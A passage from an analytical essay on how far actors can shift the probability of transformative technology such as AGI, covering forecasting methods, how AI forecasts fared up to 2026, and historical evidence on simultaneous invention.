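The calculation for a 90% outcome assumed that the chance is 90% however things stand now. But, as before, the 90% may be an average over different situations, which for brevity one can call worlds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the technology is already certain, perhaps because a state has built it in secret, and a 20% chance that its future is a coin flip. The headline figure is

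0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

Suppose a technology is certain in 80% of possible worlds and a coin flip in the other 20%, so its overall probability is 90%. If an actor halves the odds in the coin-flip worlds, the probability there falls from 50% to 33%, but nothing changes in the worlds where the technology is certain. The overall probability falls by 3.3 points to 86.7%, whereas halving the odds would lower it by 8.2 points if it were 90% in every world. To bring it down to 82%, the actor would have to cut the odds in the coin-flip worlds to a tenth of what they were, and no effort could bring it below 80%.

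There is a general rule. Write *m* for the headline figure, the average of *p* over all the worlds. For a small push that changes the log-odds equally in every world, the actor's influence is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), which is the average of p minus the average of p². The average of p² always equals m² plus the variance of p, a measure of how far the worlds differ from one another. Therefore

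average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

In the example, m(1 − m) is 0.09 and the variance in the chance across worlds is 0.04, which leaves 0.05 for the actor. If the chance were 90% in every world, the variance would be zero and the actor would have the full 0.09. If the forecaster's only doubt is about physics, so that the technology is certain in 90% of worlds and impossible in the rest, the variance is also 0.09 and nothing is left for the actor.

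For a push of this kind, an actor's influence is at most p(1 − p), where p is the headline figure, and may be as low as zero. It may be worth finding out whether the technology is already certain before spending much on it. If it is, the money can go to something else. If it has a 50% chance instead, the same effort lowers that chance by 17 percentage points.

A push may be stronger in some possible worlds than in others. A public campaign might have more effect in worlds where governments are still undecided, in which case the formula understates what it can do. A likely forecast may also contain a less certain question. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the technology has a 90% chance of existing and a 30% chance of both existing and being under public control. If it exists, the odds of public control are 1 to 2. Doubling those odds would raise the 30% to 45%, a shift of 15 points,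 whereas halving the odds that the technology exists would lower the 90% by only 8.2 points.

### When the model behind the forecast may be wrong

A person whose model gives the outcome a 99.9% chance can expect to lower it by only 0.1 points by halving the odds. Suppose they admit a 10% chance that a rival model is right and that the true chance is 50%. Their overall figure becomes

0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.9%

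Halving the odds under both models now lowers the overall probability by 1.8 percentage points, about 18 times as much as before. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the model they think is probably wrong.

This is consistent with the rule that variance reduces influence, because that rule compares forecasts with the same overall probability. Here the overall probability has fallen from 99.9% to 94.9%, which raises m(1 − m) from 0.001 to 0.048. Disagreement between the two models reduces this by 0.022, but the remaining 0.026 is still 26 times the person's starting value.

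There are good reasons to make this kind of allowance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the real probability of an outcome, one has to add up two cases:

P(outcome) = P(outcome if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(outcome if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The paper focuses on tiny probabilities but notes that the same reasoning applies to extremely high ones, which doubt about the argument lowers.

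Ord and colleagues argue that flaws are common, citing a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, and few would overturn a conclusion. But a forecast of technology and politics decades ahead relies much more on judgement than those results did, so a 10% chance of a serious error in the model doesn't seem too high.

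Yudkowsky argued, though, that mistakes about a hard engineering problem usually make it harder. He wrote that an engineer who is fundamentally wrong about rockets should expect an explosion, not an unusually good flight. If Yudkowsky is right, someone pessimistic about AI should give the hopeful rival model a probability well below 10%.

He and Christiano also warned against acting as if one convenient assumption were true. People who do this tend to do it again at the next obstacle, and after three assumptions with a 10% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Giving the rival model a 10% probability avoids that mistake, as long as people keep it at 10% when they next get bad news.

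### Outcomes that can arrive by several routes

Suppose engineers are trying three independent approaches to the technology, each with a 60% chance of success. The chance that at least one produces it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Blocking one approach lowers that chance to 84%, blocking a second lowers it to 60%, and blocking the third lowers it to zero.

Closing the first route lowers the probability by about 10 percentage points, closing the second by 24, and closing the last by 60, though each may take the same effort. The first two closures have more similar effects on the odds, since each divides them by about three. Log-odds therefore make it easier to see progress that is hard to see in the probability, but that progress is worth little unless somebody closes the other routes.

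Increasing returns favour joint effort. Imagine three governments that can each close one route to the outcome, and suppose that for each of them the burden of doing so equals the benefit of a 20-point fall in the probability. A government acting alone would lower the probability by only 10 points, so it has good reason to leave its route open. If all three act, the probability falls by 94 points, which more than makes up for the burden on each.

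Each government also gains more from closing its route as others close theirs. Once one has done so, the next gains 24 points by following, and the last gains 60. The worker deciding whether to march in a revolution faced the opposite incentive, because a march that was already large enough did not need one more person. For the governments, the difficulty is getting started, and a credible promise by one to act if the others do may be enough to overcome it.

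Real routes are seldom independent. If a single discovery would open all three, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and closing one may have almost no effect. If the closed route's engineers move to the other two and raise the chance of each from 60% to 70%, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls only from 94% to 91%.

A technology that needs several things at once is far easier to stop than one that can arrive by several routes. Suppose it requires a new material, a new factory and a change in the law, and each has a 96.5% chance of being in place. The chance of having all three is about 90%, but anyone who can block one of them can block the technology. Howes discusses a similar model of human extinction, in which a disaster has to begin, spread worldwide and then reach the last survivors. Halving the chance of any one stage halves the chance of extinction. A forecast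 of 90% is compatible with either many routes or many requirements, and the difference can matter more to an actor than the forecast itself.

### How well people divide their effort

To prevent an outcome that can happen in several ways, an actor has to block all of them. If the ways are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of blocking each one. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how well people handle such problems. They considered a decision-maker who must survive several independent catastrophes and has a fixed budget for making them less likely.

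When a probability is the product of several others, raising one of them raises the total by the same proportion. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. A five-point improvement in the first, from 4% to 9%, raises the total to 3.6%, while a 40-point improvement in the second, from 40% to 80%, raises it only to 3.2%.

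The same numbers apply to a technology that could be developed by either of two routes, one 96% likely to succeed and the other 60%. Reducing the likelier route's chance of success by five percentage points lowers the overall chance of the technology being developed more than reducing the other's by 40.

Elga and colleagues proved that the best division of the budget depends, for each risk, on the current chance of surviving it divided by how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. The lower this ratio, the more money the risk should get. For example, when two risks respond equally well to money, the decision-maker should spend on the deadlier one until the chances of surviving them are equal, and only then split the money between them.

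They then gave such problems to 2,072 Americans recruited online. Each person solved six of the 120 problems, playing the head of an organisation with an imaginary $100 million to divide among three risks. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability.

Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. A simple rule that weighed these two factors separately described their choices better than the optimal solution did.

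In a second experiment, the researchers presented the same problems as chances of avoiding each disaster. They also told some participants how many times larger the full budget would make that chance, which is nearly all one needs to find the right answer. Neither change improved the allocations. The extra figure may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

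The participants were members of the public with no experience of such decisions, and officials might do better. The problems also assumed that every extra dollar reduced a risk by the same amount. In practice returns usually diminish, which would make a more even split wiser than it was in the experiment. Still, the participants had exact figures that no real decision-maker would have. Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers could compare complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, instead of comparing projects one at a time. For a technology with several routes, that would mean estimating how much a whole plan would change the 94%, instead of how well each part closes its own route.

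### What a small shift is worth

Whether it makes sense to act depends on the size of the shift, what is at stake and the resources it would take. A shift of a hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of a war may be worth more than a shift of ten percentage points in the chance of a new tax. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention.

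If a tiny chance of affecting a huge outcome can justify an action, anyone could justify or forbid almost anything by claiming that enough was at stake. Philosophers call this standard objection Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer about the risk itself, but one person's effect on a large risk may still be tiny. A better defence is that one person's effect can be estimated from a group's rather than made up. If a thousand people working together would lower a risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by a thousandth of a point on average, and this estimate is as reliable as the one for the group.

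An actor can also make more difference when few others are working on the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI (to make it pursue the goals its developers intend) would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, and that really good work might cut this to 5%. He said he had made up the 10%, but he thought one more person could make a real difference because so few were working on alignment.

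Because of diminishing returns, the number of people already working against an outcome can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose that every doubling of that number halves the outcome's odds, and that the effect lasts long enough to matter. If 1,000 people already oppose an outcome with a 50% chance, one more lowers its probability by 0.025 percentage points. If only ten oppose an outcome that is 99% likely, one more lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, four times as much.

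## How is the probability of transformative technological change estimated?

Transformative technological change is change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters estimate its probability by extending past trends, comparing a technology with earlier ones, surveying experts, breaking an outcome into steps, or considering how likely it would be under different policies. All of these methods involve assumptions about what people will choose to do, which forecasters often leave unstated. Most recent work on transformative change is about AGI.

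### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to draw a line through past data and continue it. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as evidence of a general law of acceleration. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the argument more carefully. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but thinks new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks overall progress may also follow an S-curve.

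Early data can't settle this kind of dispute. Suppose 1% of households own some device. If ownership grows exponentially, doubling every year, it reaches 8% after three years. If the odds of owning one double every year instead, ownership follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and reaches 7.5%. That difference would be hard to detect in a survey. After seven years, though, the S-curve reaches 56%, while the exponential reaches 128%, which is impossible.

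The ceiling is known in this case, but not for most trends. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

A steady trend may also depend on growing effort. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress constant. Anyone who projects the trend forward is therefore also predicting that governments and companies will keep funding that growth.

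Forecasters who rely on trends still have to choose which one to extend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster AI progress of the previous year would last. The writer Benjamin Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) adds that he had also misread the scale of AI test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, and the two rises are also roughly equal in log-odds.

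### Comparing with earlier technologies

Suppose a forecaster knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field, and that 70 years later they haven't succeeded. The forecaster can apply a rule from the French mathematician Laplace, treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starting from the assumption that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *n* failures, the probability of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). For AGI, the probability of success in the next year is therefore 1/72, or about 1.4%.

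Each further failure lowers the figure slightly, so the chance of failing in all of the next ten years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 = 88%

That leaves a 12% chance of success within ten years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains why this is a poor estimate. In 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

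Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year by looking at *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. One of his classes is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11, which took a median of 75 years. From four such classes he settles on a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. If the first-year chance is 1 in *F*, the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

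m / (F − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where *F* is 2. With *F* at 300, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. The 70 years of failure matter much less in this case, because someone who expected the work to take centuries would have little reason to be surprised by them. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of *F*, and Davidson calls his own arguments for that choice fairly weak.

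So far the calculation has treated a year with ten researchers the same as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore also measures trials by research effort, counting each 1% increase in all the AI research ever done as one trial. He assumes that a research field normally grows 4.3% a year and that AI research grows about 11%. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a normal field, so the 70 years since 1956 count as about 174.

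The forecast now depends on how much people invest. With the same central inputs, it comes out as follows:

| Number of AI researchers, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI within the ten years |
| --- | --- |
| All research stops | 0% |
| Stays at its present level | 3.5% |
| Grows by 11% a year, as before | 5.0% |
| Grows by 25% a year | 7.4% |

The governments and companies that fund the field can jointly move the estimate anywhere in this range, but a laboratory with 1% of the field's researchers has almost no effect on it.

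Davidson also counted trials by computing power. With his central inputs, this gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. After weighing all three ways of counting trials, he put the overall chance at about 8%, and thought other reasonable inputs could give anything from 1% to 18%.

He deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers were to succeeding. In 2021 he thought this probably made his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. By 2026 the omission makes them too low, because anyone who applies the method strictly has to ignore all the capabilities AI systems have gained since. The method is more useful as a starting point, or for technologies about which nobody knows much else.

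### Asking experts

Expert surveys can include evidence that a reference class omits, but their results depend on who answers. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited to their survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the survey's creators had run. People who consider AGI a fantasy are less likely to attend those conferences or complete the survey. Fisher and Severini also suspect that many respondents had absorbed the ideas of Kurzweil and his circle. If so, some of the opinions collected in the survey repeat an existing extrapolation.

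Each expert also makes an unstated guess about investment, regulation and war unless the question rules this out, as the survey by Grace and colleagues partly did.

Experts can be badly wrong about the technology too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. According to a comment under Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, experts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to manage simple Python programming by 2025, although it could probably already do so at the time of the survey.

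### Multiplying steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. If a technology needs ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of getting the technology is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Small disagreements about each step become large disagreements about the total. If each step is 90% likely, the total is about 35%, and at 95% it is about 60%.

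AI forecasting systems also reason this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking one whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system estimated a 7% chance, because an effort to halve them would have to deal with more than 200 viruses, get treatments through trials on a small budget, and persuade people to use them against a mild illness. Funding and take-up are choices, so a government that wanted fewer colds could change them. The system also factored in how hard it is to measure a fall in infections, which affects whether anyone could confirm the outcome but not whether it happens.

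The best-known use of the method for AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, and required ten things of the world by 2043:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
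| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives 0.4%. Governments decide whether to regulate AI and largely decide whether there is a war, while investors decide how many chip factories to build. A guarantee that no government would regulate AI would raise the probability only to 0.6%, because the other nine steps would still be uncertain, but a ban could lower it to zero.

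People who use this method often estimate each step separately and forget that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the technology is fairly easy, so that each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a one-third chance that it is hard, so that each has a 50% chance. Every step, considered alone, is 80% likely. But the chance that all ten succeed is

2/3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 1/3 × 0.5¹⁰ = 40%

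which is nearly four times the 11% that comes from multiplying the averages. Someone who sees the first few steps succeed should suspect that the technology is easy and raise the estimates for the rest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They say they imagined a world in which the earlier steps had already succeeded, which made them more confident about chip factories but less confident about peace and light regulation, since AGI would frighten governments. That is the right procedure, but it is hard to carry out, because by the tenth step a forecaster has to picture a world in which nine uncertain things have all gone well, including several unlikely ones.

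A list of steps can also omit another route to the goal. If a technology has an 11% chance by the listed route and, independently, a 20% chance by one the forecaster hasn't thought of, its overall chance is 29%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic enough to cover almost any design, and that their one strong assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors. But their list includes robots because they define AGI to include physical work. AI that did only research and office work might still transform society, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will do so.

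Their deadline is still 17 years away, and they expected "stunning advancements in AI" that would fall short of their definition. AI's success in mathematics therefore doesn't refute them, but it makes their 24% estimate for the first two steps combined look much too low. If both steps were certain and nothing else changed, the total would be only 1.7%. If the running cost were also certain to fall far enough, the total would be 10%. Their remaining argument is more about robots, factories and politics than about whether anybody can invent the software.

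### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Somebody deciding whether to act wants to know how acting would change the probability of an outcome. Comparing conditional forecasts can mislead them about this, even when the forecasts are perfectly accurate. A forecaster can estimate the chance of the outcome if a government adopts some policy and subtract the chance if it doesn't, but the difference may not be the policy's effect.

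Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, early accidents will alarm people, and a strict safety law becomes much more likely:

| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of disaster without it | Chance of disaster with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous technology | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Fairly safe technology | 20% | 4% | 2% |

The law lowers the risk of disaster from 30% to 20% if the technology is dangerous, and from 4% to 2% if it is not. Always passing the law, rather than never passing it, would lower the average risk from 17% to 11%. But disaster is more likely in the futures where the law passes, because the technology is dangerous in four-fifths of those futures and only one-fifth of the others. The chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%, given the law, and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4%, or 9.2%, without it. Subtracting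 one from the other would wrongly suggest that the law adds 7 points of risk.

Statisticians call this *confounding*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives an example. Forecasters might correctly say that the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win.

Forecasters can get around this problem by making a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions, as in the table, and comparing the policy's effect within each. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI system. Forecasters still have to think of the conditions that matter, and they mustn't hold constant anything that the policy works by changing. For example, a law that prevents disasters by making companies more cautious will look useless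 if every comparison is between equally cautious companies.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because history follows only one branch. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv instead, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see its effect. Around late 2025, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People in the field think the systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a better test. On ordinary questions, AI has almost caught up with the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems in the summer round of a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

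The institute had earlier looked for the events that would be most informative about a distant outcome. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. A question scored highly if its answer was likely to change the forecast a lot.

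The new questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This estimate comes from just eight people, and their ratings show only how much they expected to change their minds. Events had not yet settled any of the questions.

An event can also be informative without being worth bringing about or preventing. A falling barometer is excellent evidence of a storm, but holding the needle in place won't stop the rain. One question concerned a "warning shot" in which AI systems shut many people out of their assets, housing, elections or the internet. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if this happened. A reader objected that such an event might alarm governments into taking precautions and so reduce the danger. Both could be right, since the event would be evidence that AI is dangerous and might also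 lead people to make it safer.

The institute's other study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The more worried participants thought that a series of increasingly destructive warning shots would lower the risk. That question was about deaths and damage, which may provoke a stronger response. The contrast could also be due to chance, since only four to six experts answered each question in the first study.

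### How forecasts of AI have fared

Todd compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Most had expected too little:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
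| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than those of most experts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

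Famous predictions give a different impression. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the anonymous tracker deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and bold claims with early deadlines are the most likely to fail. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders expect developments slightly too early. He suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

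Astral Codex Ten reports that experts disagree about what to learn from the underestimates. Some see nothing wrong with the usual methods. They argue that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a dozen forecasts that were too low may amount to one mistake, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. Others think AI is unusual, because starting from historical base rates and adjusting slightly works well elsewhere but has failed for AI year after year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

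Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecast of transformative change has to estimate how quickly people will put AI to use as well as what it will be able to do.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match the greatest human scientists and composers, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 50% estimate and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

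In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expected AGI in five to ten years; by October 2026, he expected it in two to three. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) adds that he admits using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention, so his statements are attempts to influence people as well as forecasts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects no AGI this decade. His *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) uses the strict definition Hassabis gave in January, which requires a system to do everything the human mind can, including devising a theory as original as general relativity. Marcus could be right about AGI in this sense even if Legg is right about minimal AGI.

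### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think that such disputes are mostly about the philosophy of history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think this is inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom think it is probable. Weak sceptics such as Modis accept long-range forecasting but dispute the model. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI to ten years.

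Fisher and Severini think the two camps disagree on three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how long a period of history to reason from, and whether innovation will outpace the bottlenecks that slow it down. They argue that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need a favourable answer to all three.

The case for transformative change seems to require only that progress stay exponential for long enough to produce a machine that can do most people's jobs. Such a machine will change the economy whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent.

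Fisher and Severini's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If an economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential sector, even brilliant software may change it slowly. A few more test results won't show whether growth is limited in this way. Someone who thinks past revolutions came mainly from inventions will interpret the same results differently from someone who thinks they came from the slow reorganisation of factories, laws and habits.

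They also hope that admitting how uncertain these forecasts are will give governments and companies room to assert some control.

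## Would the same technologies have appeared whoever was at work?

Other writers think governments and companies have almost no room to steer technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, predict that people will end up with much the same inventions, in much the same order and form, whatever they now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. They expect AI that replaces workers to be far more competitive than AI that only assists them, so they conclude that somebody will inevitably build it.

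All three write for Mechanize, which is recruiting engineers to automate the whole economy. Drago, who wrote a point-by-point reply, has his own company, Workshop Labs, and wants the industry to build AI that assists people. Both sides have a stake in the debate, but both rely on historical evidence that other people can check.

The argument for convergence starts with the dependence of inventions on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before learning to generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree and stress that nobody designed it. Drago accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones. But we can't infer from this whether people who have lenses will go on to make a telescope, or when. The case for convergence therefore needs evidence that people usually do make what earlier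 inventions allow. Barnett and colleagues argue that inventors who had never heard of each other have often made the same thing at about the same time, and that societies with no contact have developed alike.

### Inventors who arrived together

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither of whom knew of the other, both made aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it. Smelters still use this method. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

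Sociologists have long collected cases of people independently making the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922. Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961, and noted that different people had independently recognized this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. He concluded that multiple discovery was normal in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

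A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, any more than a list of lottery winners can show the chance of winning. Critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what made two discoveries the same. To find a rate, researchers have to start from a whole population of discoveries and count how many had more than one discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts, and the writer Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, made another:

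| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
| --- | --- |
| Projects of scientists surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| US patents, judged by formal disputes, 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

In the 1966 survey, 1.2% of 1,947 academics said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance over a whole project was about twice that. The protein figure is probably the most reliable, because structural biologists deposit their finished models in a shared database, usually in confidence until publication, so the database also includes work by teams that were beaten to a result. The figure for technical terms is too high, because one author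 could introduce the same word in two papers. Clancy settles on 2–3% for scientific discoveries.

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applications covered the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. It decided only 1,329 of these cases in 17 years, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

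The economist Michaël Bikard looked for simultaneous discoveries by finding pairs of scientific papers that later papers repeatedly cited together, in the same brackets, as if they shared credit for one finding. He found 10,927 pairs. Many had appeared back to back in the same journal, which is one way editors acknowledge a simultaneous discovery. That is a tiny number compared with the 29.3 million papers in the database, but the method misses most simultaneous discoveries because it works only when both papers are well cited and the full text of several papers citing them is available. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard presents the pairs mainly as a way to study why one version of an idea succeeds and the other doesn't. He also points out that two teams can share credit for a scientific discovery, but the patent system requires a choice between them,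 which makes simultaneous inventions harder to see.

### What publication hides

All these counts miss people who would have made a discovery if somebody else hadn't published it first. A chemist who reads that a rival has solved a problem has good reason to work on something else, and an inventor can't patent something that is already patented.

Counting inventions made by more than one person can greatly understate how often someone else would have replaced the first inventor. Suppose that for some class of inventions there is a 15% chance each year that a second inventor will succeed, and that news of the first success stops everyone else after a year. Historians will then find two inventors in only 15% of cases. Yet if the first inventor had never lived, there would have been a 96% chance that someone else made the invention within 20 years.

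Clancy does the same calculation with the figures for ordinary science. If a rival has a 2–3% chance of publishing an idea in any given year, the chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years is 54–67%. If the 2–3% applies to each two-year project instead, that chance rises to 74–82%. These figures assume a constant yearly chance of publication, but it could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge or fall as the field loses interest.

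Patents provide evidence over a longer period, though it is imprecise. Over roughly a decade, examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of American patents as grounds for rejecting a later application that wasn't new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections were serious enough to defeat the application, which would mean that inventors repeated up to 8% of patented inventions in a decade. Some of these applicants were probably adapting an invention they had read about, so the figure may overstate independent invention. But it also leaves out everyone who searched the records, found the patent and gave up. Publication does prevent some repeats. When the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, often years earlier than before, the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5–15%.

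A better test is whether scientists who are cut off from each other still work on the same things. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85% from their pre-war level. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war, which we would not expect if science followed a single path.

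The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole fields that Americans worked on comparatively little. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the barriers came down, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

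Neither separation was complete, and both are evidence more about research topics than about machines. Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics doesn't seem to have transformed the field. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides had found them.

### Why major inventions are different

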